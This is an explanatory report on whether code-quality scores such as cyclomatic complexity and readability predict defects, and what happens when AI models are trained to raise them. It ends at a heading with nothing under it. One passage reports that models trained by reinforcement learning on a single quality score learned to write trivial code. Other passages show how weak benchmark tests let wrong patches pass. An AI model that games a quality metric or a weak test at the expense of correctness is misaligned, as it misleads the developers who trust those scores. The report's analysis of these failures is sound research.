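# Code-quality scores and correctness: do they track each other, and what happens when AI models are trained to raise the scores?

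## What it means for a quality score to track correctness

Code quality loosely means the properties that make a program pleasant to work with, such as clear names, short functions, simple control flow, consistent style and useful comments. Programmers have long judged one another's work by these properties, and automatic tools now measure many of them. AI models write a large share of new code, and developers use the same measurements to rank the models' output and to train the next models. Code can score well on every measurement and still give wrong answers, so it matters how well the scores predict errors in ordinary code and how training a model to raise the scores affects errors.

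The word "quality" has no settled meaning. Amit and Feitelson, in *Corrective Commit Probability*, point out that some researchers mean the product as its users see it, some mean the code as developers see it, and some put correctness first. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code, separates correctness from readability and maintainability. This report needs the same separation, because a score that counted correctness as part of quality would track it by definition.

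A program is functionally correct if it does what its specification requires on every valid input. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this for arbitrary programs, so in practice people run tests and treat a pass as an estimate of correctness. A defect is an error in the code that makes it behave wrongly. A quality proxy is a measurable property of code that stands in for correctness or maintainability. One example is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code, roughly the number of decision points plus one. Others are the number of warnings from a static analyzer (a tool that inspects code without running it), the number of code smells (patterns such as a very long method, which suggest poor design but aren't errors themselves) and the amount of documentation. According to Kadam, researchers have found empirical reasons to doubt every one of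 these metrics.

### Two leap-year functions

In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Here are two Python functions meant to identify leap years.

```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    """Return True if the given Gregorian year is a leap year."""
    return year % 4 == 0

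def f(y):
    return y%4==0 and y%100!=0 or y%400==0
```

The first function is wrong and the second is right, even though the first looks better. The first has a descriptive name, a line of documentation and a single condition. A tool that counts each `and` and `or` as a decision point gives it a cyclomatic complexity of 1, against 3 for the second, and a style checker will flag the second function's missing spaces.

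The calendar repeats every 400 years, and in each cycle the tidy function is wrong for three years, the century years not divisible by 400. It therefore gives the right answer for a random year with probability 397/400, or 0.9925. The chance that it passes ten independent random tests is 0.9925 to the tenth power, about 0.927, so ten tests expose the error only about 7% of the time. It takes 93 random years to have a better than even chance of exposing the error, though a tester who thinks of trying 1900 needs only that one test. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests that use only years within living memory will never catch the error.

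### How field studies count defects

Researchers who study real software have no complete specification to check it against, so they count the errors that somebody found and fixed. They work from the issue tracker, where people report bugs and request features, and the version history, a sequence of saved changes called commits, each with a short message. The standard way to link the two is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005.

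*Issues with SZZ* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2019) describes how the SZZ algorithm works. The algorithm looks for a number in a commit message and an issue with the same number. It then checks four things: whether the issue was ever marked as fixed, whether the commit's author was assigned to it, whether the message repeats the issue's title or description, and whether one of the changed files is attached to the issue. It labels the commit a bug fix if at least two of these checks pass, or if one passes and the message also contains a word like "bug". The files changed in that commit then count as defective. To find when the bug was introduced, the algorithm traces each line the fix touched back to the last commit that had changed it.

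When a project has no usable issue tracker, researchers search its commit messages for words that suggest a bug fix. *The Repeat Offenders* (2025), a study of bug-prone methods, uses a broad list of words that misses hardly any fixes but includes many unrelated changes, and a strict list that includes fewer unrelated changes but misses more fixes.

The resulting labels are poor. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 issue reports from five Java projects by hand. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were feature requests, documentation problems or other work, and that 39% of the files marked defective had never had a bug. Links between reports and fixes are also often missing. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, could link only 686 of 1,383 fixed bugs in the Apache web server to a commit, and 2,754 of 33,924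 in OpenOffice. In 38 Apache projects, Herbold and colleagues found that only about half of the commits SZZ labels as bug fixes really are, and that it misses about a fifth of the real ones. Commits that do fix a bug usually contain other changes too. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* reports that only 17% to 32% of the changes in these commits repair the bug, though the share is 66% to 87% in production code files.

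Random mistakes of this kind mostly make a real relationship between a quality score and defects look weaker than it is. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can create a relationship or hide one. Bird and colleagues found systematic mistakes in data from the Apache web server, where developers had linked 63% of the fixed minor bugs but only 15% of the "blockers", the bugs severe enough to stop work. A study of the linked bugs would therefore mostly cover minor ones. Amit and Feitelson add that a project may have many recorded fixes because its developers are good at finding bugs.

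Such a study would record no bug in the tidy leap-year function. In a booking system that handles only this century's dates up to 2099, nobody would report one. If a programmer did fix the function by adding a new line above the `return`, SZZ would have no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) describes this limitation, which applies to every fix that only adds code.

### How AI benchmarks count failures

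Benchmarks for AI models have an easier job, since somebody can write the task and the tests together. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set the pattern with HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model sees a description of the function but not the hidden tests, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes them all. The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate is

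pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random all fail. With 3 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, about 0.53. Chen and colleagues moved to tests because the older practice, scoring a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, often gave wrong programs higher marks than right ones.

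Later benchmarks use real projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model must write a patch, or set of edits, to solve each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the grader runs tests that failed before the patch and must now pass, along with tests that already passed and must still pass.

Hidden tests can be too weak. Testing eight random years would expose the error in the tidy leap-year function about 6% of the time. An extended version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 test cases per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), and testing 764 random years would expose the error 99.7% of the time. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The new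 tests rejected 2,184 of them, almost 20%. In one case, very similar to the leap-year error, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion that any other kind of value needs. Yu and colleagues generated their tests with AI models, so some of the rejections may be mistakes, although they looked for tests that failed equivalent code and loosened them.

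Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, in an audit of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes a comparison by the company Datacurve, which used an AI model to judge each patch on a sample of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro's tests passed 8.5% of wrong solutions and failed 24% of correct ones. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

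Many of the faulty tests are too strict, requiring details that the task never mentioned. Code that follows the project's conventions is more likely to match those details by chance, so a benchmark with such tests could rate conventional code as more correct even when it isn't.

### Four meanings of "tracks"

The claim that a readability score tracks correctness could mean any of four things, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

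In the weakest sense, a quality score tracks correctness if code with better scores tends to have fewer defects. Researchers can test for this correlation in any large collection of code with scores and defect counts. If it holds, a team can use the score to decide which files to inspect first, whatever causes the correlation.

A stronger claim is that the score still correlates with defects when the code being compared is the same length. Longer files tend to have more defects and worse scores simply because they contain more code, a problem known as size confounding. To rule it out, a study has to compare code of similar length or include length in the statistical model. If the correlation then disappears, counting lines would have predicted defects just as well as the score did.

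The causal claim is that changing the score changes the number of defects. A correlation between scores and defects in code of equal size doesn't establish this. Careful programmers may both write documentation and remember century years, in which case their care explains both. To test the claim, researchers would need to improve the score of some code, ideally chosen at random, leave comparable code alone, and count the errors in both. Adding documentation to the ugly leap-year function and removing it from the tidy one would reverse much of the difference in their scores without changing what either function returns.

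The last claim is that the score still tracks correctness when someone selects outputs or trains a model to raise it. Testing this takes a separate experiment, in which researchers optimize for the score and measure correctness with held-out tests, which are not used in the optimization. Data on human programmers can't settle the question, because people who document their code well may also check it well, while a model rewarded for documentation can learn to write it without checking the code. With enough optimization, the score may keep rising while correctness stops improving or even falls, which is called over-optimization.

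### How a score acts on a model

A quality score usually comes from a static analyzer, a rubric, or a reward model. A static analyzer's score might be minus the number of warnings it reports. A rubric is a written list of criteria, which a second language model (an LLM judge) marks as met or not met. A reward model is a neural network that learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In the common version, the network gives answers A and B the numbers r(A) and r(B), and training fits them so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches the probability that the person or model choosing between them prefers A.

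Best-of-n is the simplest use of a score. The model writes *n* answers, the grader scores them, and the user keeps the top one, all without changing the model. How much this helps depends almost entirely on the grader. Chen and colleagues' model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, picking an answer that passed the tests raised the figure to 77.5%, while picking the answer the model had given the highest average probability raised it to only 44.5%. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives a more recent example from SWE-bench Verified, with three candidate patches per problem from three different models. The average candidate succeeded 76.1% of the time and an LLM judge's choice 78.2%. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, so the judge captured about a quarter of the available gain. A bad grader can make results worse. If a model writes the short,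 wrong leap-year rule once in ten attempts and the full rule otherwise, and the grader gives simpler code higher scores, best-of-10 returns the wrong function whenever the ten include one, which is 65% of the time.

In preference tuning, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and train the model to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It compares the model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy from before the training, which discourages the model from drifting too far from that copy. JetBrains used DPO on its code-completion model, Mellum, because the model still wrote long-winded, hard-to-read code and sometimes left functions as empty stubs. *Mellum* (2025) describes sampling several completions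 for the same input, having an LLM judge score them, and training on the resulting "good" and "bad" examples. What a model learns depends on the criteria for choosing the better answer, which can vary widely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) treats correctness, code smells, complexity and conciseness as separate preferences.

Reinforcement learning goes further because it changes the model as the model produces new answers. In a typical round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the grader gives each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. Over many rounds, it can reach answers that it would almost never have written at the start, which best-of-n with a modest *n* can't do. The reward can be any of the scores above. In one variant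 in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. *Autorubric* (2026) scores each criterion separately. Its trial run used 402 instruction-following prompts with about seven criteria each. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

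## Cyclomatic complexity and the effect of program size

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a way to find the parts of a program that would be hard to test or maintain. Nearly every tool that measures code now reports it. Researchers have argued for some forty years about whether it predicts defects better than a count of lines of code.

### Counting the paths

To calculate the number, treat the code as a graph. Each node is a statement, or a run of statements that always execute one after another, and each edge is a possible step from one node to the next. With e edges, n nodes and p separate pieces (normally one per function), the complexity is

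v = e − n + 2p

The tidy leap-year function has two nodes, the check on 4 and the return, with one edge between them. Its complexity is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1.

The ugly function has four nodes: the checks on 4, 100 and 400, and the return. Python skips any check that can't change the result. A year that isn't divisible by 4 goes straight to the check on 400, and a year divisible by 4 but not by 100 goes straight to the return. These two skips and the three steps from each node to the next make five edges, so the cyclomatic complexity is 5 − 4 + 2 = 3.

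In practice nobody draws the graph, because the formula equals the number of conditions plus one, as Shepperd explains in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988). McCabe counted each part of a compound condition separately, because he saw `if a and b` as one `if` nested inside another. Some tools ignore the Boolean operators and would give both leap-year functions a score of 1. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues found in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* that ignoring the operators changed the score for 1.3 million of 17.6 million Java methods and 1.5 million of 6.3 million C functions.

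McCabe meant cyclomatic complexity as a guide to testing, because it counts the paths that combine to give every possible route through the code. To cover the three paths of the ugly function, a tester has to try a year like 2023, a year like 2024 and a century year. The tidy function has only one path, so a single test with any year covers it, but with nearly every year that test would miss the error. The measure counts only the paths in the code as written, so leaving out a necessary branch lowers it.

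McCabe suggested splitting up any module that scored above 10, though he allowed exceptions such as long case statements. In Landman and colleagues' collection, 97% of Java methods and about 86% of C functions fall below that limit.

### Early evidence on defects

It's reasonable to expect complex code to have more defects, because every branch is another case the programmer can get wrong and heavily branched code is harder to follow. Some early studies found that it did. Shepperd highlights one by Henry and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between complexity and errors in 165 procedures from the Unix operating system. However, they seem to have left out the procedures with no errors, which may have inflated the result.

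Other results were much weaker, and a few went the opposite way. Basili and Perricone found that modules with higher complexity had fewer errors per thousand lines. Shepperd calls the record "quite erratic" and says its clearest result is that complexity rises with the number of lines. In over a third of the studies he considered, the line count was a better predictor than cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe had proposed because he thought line counts were inadequate.

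He also complained that code with no branches scores 1 however long it is, and that an `if` scores the same with or without an `else`. Of 26 rules from a well-known book on programming style, only two always lower the score when a programmer follows them.

More recent data show the same close relationship to size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) used several measures of object-oriented code, in which programmers group related methods into classes. One of them, weighted methods per class (WMC), adds up a class's methods, often weighting each by its cyclomatic complexity. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the number of defects for five large open-source Java projects. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of classes, and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often.

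| Project | WMC and defects | Lines of code and defects |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse JDT | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Eclipse Equinox | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Apache Lucene | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Eclipse Mylyn | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Eclipse PDE | 0.19 | 0.21 |

WMC predicts defects in all five projects, but it isn't noticeably better than the line count in any of them, and in Mylyn it is worse.

### Holding size constant

El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, explain the problem with an invented example of 220 classes, half of them large and half small. In the example, 91% of the large classes and 9% of the small ones are faulty, whether they have high coupling (many links to other classes) or low coupling. But 90% of the high-coupling classes are large, so coupling looks dangerous when size is ignored, with 83% of high-coupling classes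 faulty against 17% of low-coupling ones.

They then looked for this pattern in 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. Users had reported failures, which developers had traced to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, El Emam and colleagues modelled the odds that a class was faulty, first using the metric alone and then using the metric and lines of code together.

Their version of WMC did weight each method by its cyclomatic complexity, and its correlation with lines of code was 0.88. When WMC was the only predictor, a rise of one standard deviation in it multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74. With size in the model, that figure dropped to 0.80 and was no longer statistically significant, while a rise of one standard deviation in size multiplied the odds by 2.37. Every other metric that had predicted faults by itself also lost significance when size was added. Controlling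 for who had written each class, which was possible for 159 of the 174 classes, did not change these results.

This is good evidence that the earlier studies exaggerated the metrics' value, but weaker evidence that complexity has no effect. The coefficient and p-value for WMC imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 for the size-adjusted figure, which still includes the original 1.74. Complex classes were nearly always long, so the sample had few classes that could show the effect of complexity separately from that of size. El Emam and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. When they reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes, several design measures, such as the number of events a class handles, remained associated with defects after they controlled for size.

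A partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together when a third stays fixed, shows how a respectable correlation can vanish like this. Suppose complexity has a correlation of 0.50 with defects, size has a correlation of 0.55 with defects, and size and complexity have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The partial correlation between complexity and defects, with size held constant, is

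(0.50 − 0.55 × 0.90) / √((1 − 0.55²)(1 − 0.90²)) = 0.005 / 0.364 ≈ 0.01

Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 between complexity and defects, which is almost all of the 0.50. Complexity explains less of the correlation between size and defects. With complexity held constant, size still has a partial correlation of about 0.26 with defects, even though the two predict defects almost equally well on their own.

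The answer depends heavily on how closely size and complexity correlate in real code. The partial correlation for complexity would be 0.12 if that correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.90, and 0.24 if it were 0.63.

Holding size constant can also leave out some of the harm that complexity causes. A programmer who adds a branch usually adds lines too, and those extra lines may themselves lead to errors. Tahir and colleagues cite a related objection by Evanco (2003), who argued that adding class size to a defect model can make the model inconsistent. The correlations can't show whether size increases complexity or the reverse. A comparison at equal length is still useful because it tests whether the score gives a team any information that a line count wouldn't.

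### Evidence from larger samples

El Emam and colleagues studied whole classes, and adding up the methods in a class strengthens the link between complexity and size. Landman and colleagues measured the link for single methods and functions, using about 13,000 Java projects and 9,800 C packages. Line counts explained 40% of the variation in complexity in Java and 44% in C, while earlier studies of single routines had reported 51% to 96%. When Landman and colleagues added up the methods or functions in each file, their figures rose to 73% for Java and 70% for C. They conclude that complexity isn't just another way to count lines.

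The 40% figure understates how closely cyclomatic complexity and line count are related, because it measures how well a straight line fits the data, and a few enormous functions worsen the fit. Many of these functions seem to have been generated by other programs. Without the longest 0.1% of functions, line count explains 59% of the variation in cyclomatic complexity in Java and 67% in C. The rank correlation, which reflects only whether longer functions tend to have more branches, is 0.80 in Java and 0.83 in C even with the longest functions included.

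Size and complexity are less closely correlated in long methods. Among the longest tenth of Java methods, those with 20 lines or more, the rank correlation is only 0.50, though part of the drop comes from comparing a narrower range of lengths. Half of all Java methods have three lines or fewer and hardly any room to branch, so a complexity score is most likely to add information beyond length in the long ones. Landman and colleagues showed that complexity could carry extra information about errors, but they didn't look at defects to test whether it does.

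Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the debate*, tested whether complexity predicts anything beyond size, partly in response to Gil and Lalouche's 2017 study of whole files. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, Gil and Lalouche found that each metric's link with later code changes could be explained by its link with size, and concluded that size was the only valid metric.

Chowdhury and colleagues used 733,577 methods from 47 Java projects to show that dividing complexity by the number of lines, as many researchers do, doesn't remove the effect of size. Complexity starts at 1, so a three-line method with no branches scores 0.33 per line, while a 30-line method with four decision points scores only 0.17. The division makes short methods look complex, and the adjusted score ends up negatively correlated with size.

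They then used regression to compare size alone with size plus a metric, and found that the metrics still helped to predict how much a method would change in its first two years. Some metrics helped only for certain methods. Nesting depth, for example, predicted change less well in large methods than in small ones, because it stops rising at some point while cyclomatic complexity keeps growing.

This is the strongest evidence here that complexity measures more than size, but it concerns changes, not bugs. Chowdhury and colleagues decided against counting bugs because searching commit messages for bug fixes is too unreliable. They argue that a metric that predicts changes probably predicts bugs as well, since methods that change often tend to have more bugs. But people also change methods to add features, and complexity might predict those changes without predicting bugs.

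Tahir and colleagues counted 6,603 defects in 23 Java systems. They used mediation analysis, which splits a metric's link with defects into an indirect part that is explained by size and a direct part that remains after controlling for size. They report a fairly consistent effect of size for only one metric, coupling between objects, where the effect appeared in 13 of the 23 systems, compared with two for WMC.

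The apparent contradiction with El Emam and colleagues comes largely from how Tahir and colleagues counted. They recorded a mediating effect of size only when the metric's direct effect on defects was also statistically significant. In Apache Xerces, the total effect of WMC on the number of defects was 0.074, of which 0.065 ran through size, and the remaining 0.010 wasn't significant. In Mylyn, the effect that ran through size was larger than the total, and the direct effect was slightly negative and not significant. Tahir and colleagues list both as cases where size had no mediating effect, yet in both the link between WMC and defects nearly disappears once size is in the model, as El Emam and colleagues had found. Their count does favor coupling, which kept a direct link with defects in at least 13 systems.

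In the largest recent comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C and had three AI coding assistants write their own versions from the functions' documentation. They also released CQBench, a benchmark of 27,346 tasks drawn from this material. The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half the cyclomatic complexity, so a comparison that ignored length would make the AI code look much simpler.

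In the human-written Java, the rank correlation with defects was about 0.49 for complexity and 0.55 for line count, close to the figures in the worked example. With size held constant, the correlation for complexity fell to 0.13. Most of the correlation also disappeared in the human-written Python and C. For security weaknesses, no measure kept a correlation stronger than 0.21 in any language, whether people or AI models wrote the code.

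These "defects" are warnings from static analyzers, though, and Improta and colleagues didn't test whether the functions gave the right answers. Even the 0.13 may be too high, because some of the warnings are about complexity itself. The Java analyzer's rule against high cyclomatic complexity produced 15,435 of the 202,129 warnings in the human-written code, more than any other rule. A similar rule for Cognitive Complexity, a variant meant to reflect how hard code is to understand, produced 13,065 more.

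The relationship was reversed in DeepSeek-Coder's code. Among functions of equal size, the simpler ones had more warnings about functions and classes, with correlations of −0.29 in Python and −0.26 in Java. Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model often writing simple class scaffolding and leaving parts of it unused. They don't think simple code is worse in general.

Scores that combine several metrics can hide the effect of size. The maintainability index, which many tools report, is a good example. The version that Chowdhury and colleagues used is

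171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 × (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

where V is the Halstead volume, a measure of how many symbols the code contains and how varied they are. Doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points through the last term alone, as much as adding 49 decision points. In Improta and colleagues' human-written Java, the index had a correlation of −0.51 with defects, which looks impressive until size is held constant and it becomes −0.01.

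### Predicting defects from a file's history

Researchers can also predict faults from a file's history instead of its text, using measures such as how much of the file people have changed recently or how many faults it has had before. These process measures are often better predictors than measures of the code itself. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (Nagappan and Ball, 2005) studied Windows Server 2003. The raw amount of change predicted defects poorly, but measures of change relative to factors such as a component's size distinguished fault-prone components from the rest with 89% accuracy.

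*How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2013) compared process metrics with code metrics across 85 releases of 12 open-source projects. The code metrics were generally less useful, partly because they hardly change from one release to the next. Models built on them kept flagging the same files, which had relatively few defects for their size.

### Lowering the number

A measure can predict faults without causing them, so changing it may not prevent any. For example, a file's past faults and recent changes help to predict its future faults, but deleting old bug reports or leaving bugs unfixed to avoid changes wouldn't make the file safer. El Emam and colleagues point out that a programming guideline, such as a limit on a metric, needs evidence that the metric causes faults. None of the studies described here provides that evidence, because none lowered the complexity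 of some code and counted the errors afterwards.

The effect on errors would depend on how the programmer lowered the cyclomatic complexity. One way is to split the ugly leap-year function in two.

```python
def f(y):
    return y%4==0 and g(y)

def g(y):
    return y%100!=0 or y%400==0
```

The code gives the same answers as before, but the highest complexity of any function falls from 3 to 2, so the code does better against a per-function limit. The total rises from 3 to 4 because each new function adds one, as Shepperd points out.

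Another way is to store the 97 remainders that mark a leap year in the 400-year cycle and check whether `y % 400` is among them. This lowers the complexity to 1, and the answers are still right if the list is correct. Shepperd describes an argument by Humphreys that replacing conditions with a table lowers the score without reducing the testing needed, because all the boundary cases remain.

Dropping the century rule also brings the complexity down to 1, but it wrongly makes 1900 a leap year. This version and the table have the same complexity score, so anyone who uses the score as a target also needs tests. The risk is real for AI models, since Kadam found cases in which models trained by reinforcement learning to improve a single automated quality score learned to write trivial code.

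## Readability: perceived, measured and real understanding

Unlike cyclomatic complexity, readability scores take into account names, spacing and line length, which are among the first things a reader notices. Readable code should have fewer defects, the usual argument goes, because reviewers and later editors understand it better, so they notice more mistakes and make fewer of their own. A readability score can predict defects in this way only if it reflects how well people really understand the code, which may differ from how easy they think it is.

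### Building a score from opinions

Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, built the first general readability score for code. They asked 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia to rate 100 snippets of Java from 1 to 5. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and each had three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, plus any nearby comments and blank lines. Buse and Weimer gave no detailed definition of readability, because they wanted the students' intuitions.

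The students agreed moderately well. On average, one student's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average ratings of the whole group.

Buse and Weimer then described each snippet with 25 numbers, including the average and maximum line length, the number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) per line, and the number of comments and blank lines. They labelled a snippet "more readable" if its average rating was at least 3.14, a cutoff that fell in a natural gap between two clusters of ratings. They then trained classifiers to predict the label from the 25 numbers. The readability score of a piece of code is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the code is "more readable". The best classifiers labelled 75% to 80% of the snippets correctly.

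The score had a correlation of 0.71 with the students' average ratings, compared with 0.55 for a typical student. Buse and Weimer call the score "just as good" as a human, but the classifier had learned to predict the average, while each student was giving a personal opinion. The comparison shows that the score imitates the group's taste, but it doesn't show that the score judges code better than a person does.

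The most useful features were the number of identifiers per line and the line length. Comments had about a third of the predictive power of the best feature, and the average length of identifiers had almost none. None of the features depends on what the code computes. In a Java version of the ugly leap-year function, changing the 400 to 500 would make it return wrong answers for 2400 and 2500 without altering any of the 25 feature values.

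Buse and Weimer warn against treating their readability model as advice on how to write code. For example, snippets with more blank lines got better ratings, but adding five blank lines after every line of a program doesn't necessarily make it easier to read. An AI model trained to raise the score might learn to do that. Real improvements can also go unrewarded. *Improving Source Code Readability* (2019) examined 548 changes that developers had described as making their code more readable, and found that existing readability models failed to capture the improvement.

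### Readability scores and signs of bugs

Buse and Weimer applied their score to 15 open-source Java programs with over 2.2 million lines of code. They checked whether functions it labelled "less readable" were more likely to have three signs of trouble: a warning from FindBugs, a static analyzer for Java; code churn, meaning a change between two releases; and the word "bug" in the commit messages for the latest changes to the function's lines.

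In the table, precision is the share of "less readable" functions that had the sign, and recall is the share of functions with the sign that the score labelled "less readable". The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two. All figures are averages across programs.

| Sign of trouble | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindBugs warning | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Change between releases | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
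| Commit message mentioning a bug | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The F-measures are hard to interpret because, for warnings and churn, Buse and Weimer used equal numbers of functions with and without each. Labelling every function "less readable" would therefore have given an F-measure of 0.67, higher than the readability score achieved. The precision and recall are more informative. For warnings, they imply that the score picked out 48% of the functions with a warning and only about 5% of those without one. If 7% of a program's functions have warnings, about 40% of the functions the score picks out would have one, nearly six times the rate in the whole program.

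However, a FindBugs warning may not be a real defect, as Buse and Weimer acknowledge. The warnings are another proxy for quality, so the correlation shows that two proxies agree. Buse and Weimer's measure of churn also included changes to spacing, so a function could count as changed because somebody had tidied its layout.

The commit messages are the closest of the three to evidence of real defects, although searching them for keywords is unreliable. Buse and Weimer also used the latest version of each program, which already contained the fixes, so a fix that added an awkward special case may itself have lowered the function's score.

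Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, repeated the FindBugs test on 20 Java systems with 3 million lines of code. About 7,000 of the 103,000 methods had a warning. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random method with a warning gets a worse readability score than a random method without one, with 0.5 being the result of guessing.

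The original Buse and Weimer model had an average AUC of 0.717, and a version retrained on newer ratings had 0.724. Scalabrino and colleagues also built a model that includes features of the code's wording, such as whether comments and identifiers use the same terms. It matched human ratings about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the older model, and its average AUC for warnings was 0.770. The AUC ranged from 0.573 to 0.900 across systems.

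The replication makes it fairly certain that methods with low readability scores get more FindBugs warnings, but neither study compared methods of the same length, so differences in length could explain much of the link. A long method is also more likely to contain at least one line from a bug fix, and Buse and Weimer counted any method with such a line as buggy. They tried to keep length out of the score by using only averages and maximums per line, but longer methods tend to have higher maximums because they have more chances to include one very long line. Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu later predicted the same students' ratings with just three features, including the number of lines. According to Scalabrino and colleagues, this simpler model was more accurate than the original.

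The replication's results for one category of warning fit this explanation. The readability score predicted most kinds of warning with an average AUC above 0.7, but its AUC for "malicious code" warnings was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Many of these warnings concern very short methods that only return a stored value, and a score that partly reflects length would do badly on them. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, raise the same concern about code comprehension research in general. They found that a method's length correlates strongly with earlier comprehension metrics and may have confounded earlier results.

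Scalabrino and colleagues suggest instead that mistakes survive in unreadable code because nobody notices them. Their example is a 66-line method that creates a set of items and updates it in four places, though the set has no effect on the result. Someone would probably have spotted the useless code if the method had been shorter and clearer. They add that developers can sometimes make code more readable without removing the warning.

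### Perceived and actual understanding

Their suggestion holds only if people understand readable code better. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested whether readability or any other available metric could predict understanding. They showed 63 people, including 38 bachelor's students and 13 professional developers, up to eight Java methods each from a set of 50. The methods were roughly 30 to 70 lines long, and participants could look at related code and search the web.

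After reading a method, participants clicked a button to say whether they understood it, which measured perceived understanding. If they said they did, the website hid the code and asked them three questions, such as what an abbreviation meant, what a call to another method was for, and why the code used an external library. Actual understanding was the share of questions they answered correctly, and participants who said they couldn't understand the method scored zero. The researchers called a method deceptive for a participant who claimed to understand it but answered fewer than two questions correctly.

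Participants said they understood the method in about 69% of the 444 evaluations. About 20% of all evaluations were deceptive, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding were wrong by this standard.

The researchers compared these results with 121 metrics. Most measured the code itself, including its cyclomatic complexity and readability, while others measured its documentation or the reader's experience. After they removed near-duplicates, 73 metrics remained. None had a rank correlation stronger than 0.16 with perceived understanding, actual understanding, reading time or deceptiveness, and 51 had none stronger than 0.1.

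People were slightly less likely to say they had understood methods with very long lines (−0.13), which matches Buse and Weimer's finding that people dislike long lines. The strongest correlation with actual understanding was for textual coherence, a measure of how much vocabulary the blocks of a method share. Methods with more shared vocabulary were understood slightly less well (−0.16), the opposite of what was expected. Combining the metrics helped, but the best model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with actual understanding and were off by about one question in three on average.

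The study is good evidence against treating a readability score as a measure of understanding, at least for methods of this size, but it doesn't show that readability is useless. Each method had only about nine evaluations, and the results depended slightly more on who was reading than on which method they read. People who already knew the external library had an advantage that no measure of the code could capture. The questions also didn't test whether people would notice a bug.

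Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues illustrate the difference with four lines of code that fetch a web cookie and add it to a request. The code is short and the names are clear, so it would score highly on any readability metric. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or cause an error. Similarly, the leap-year function is easy to follow, but only a reader who remembers the rule about century years will see that it's wrong.

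The researchers also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. Three said they understood the most deceptive method, but when asked to explain it, one of them realized he didn't know why it contained a loop.

### Reading time and correct answers

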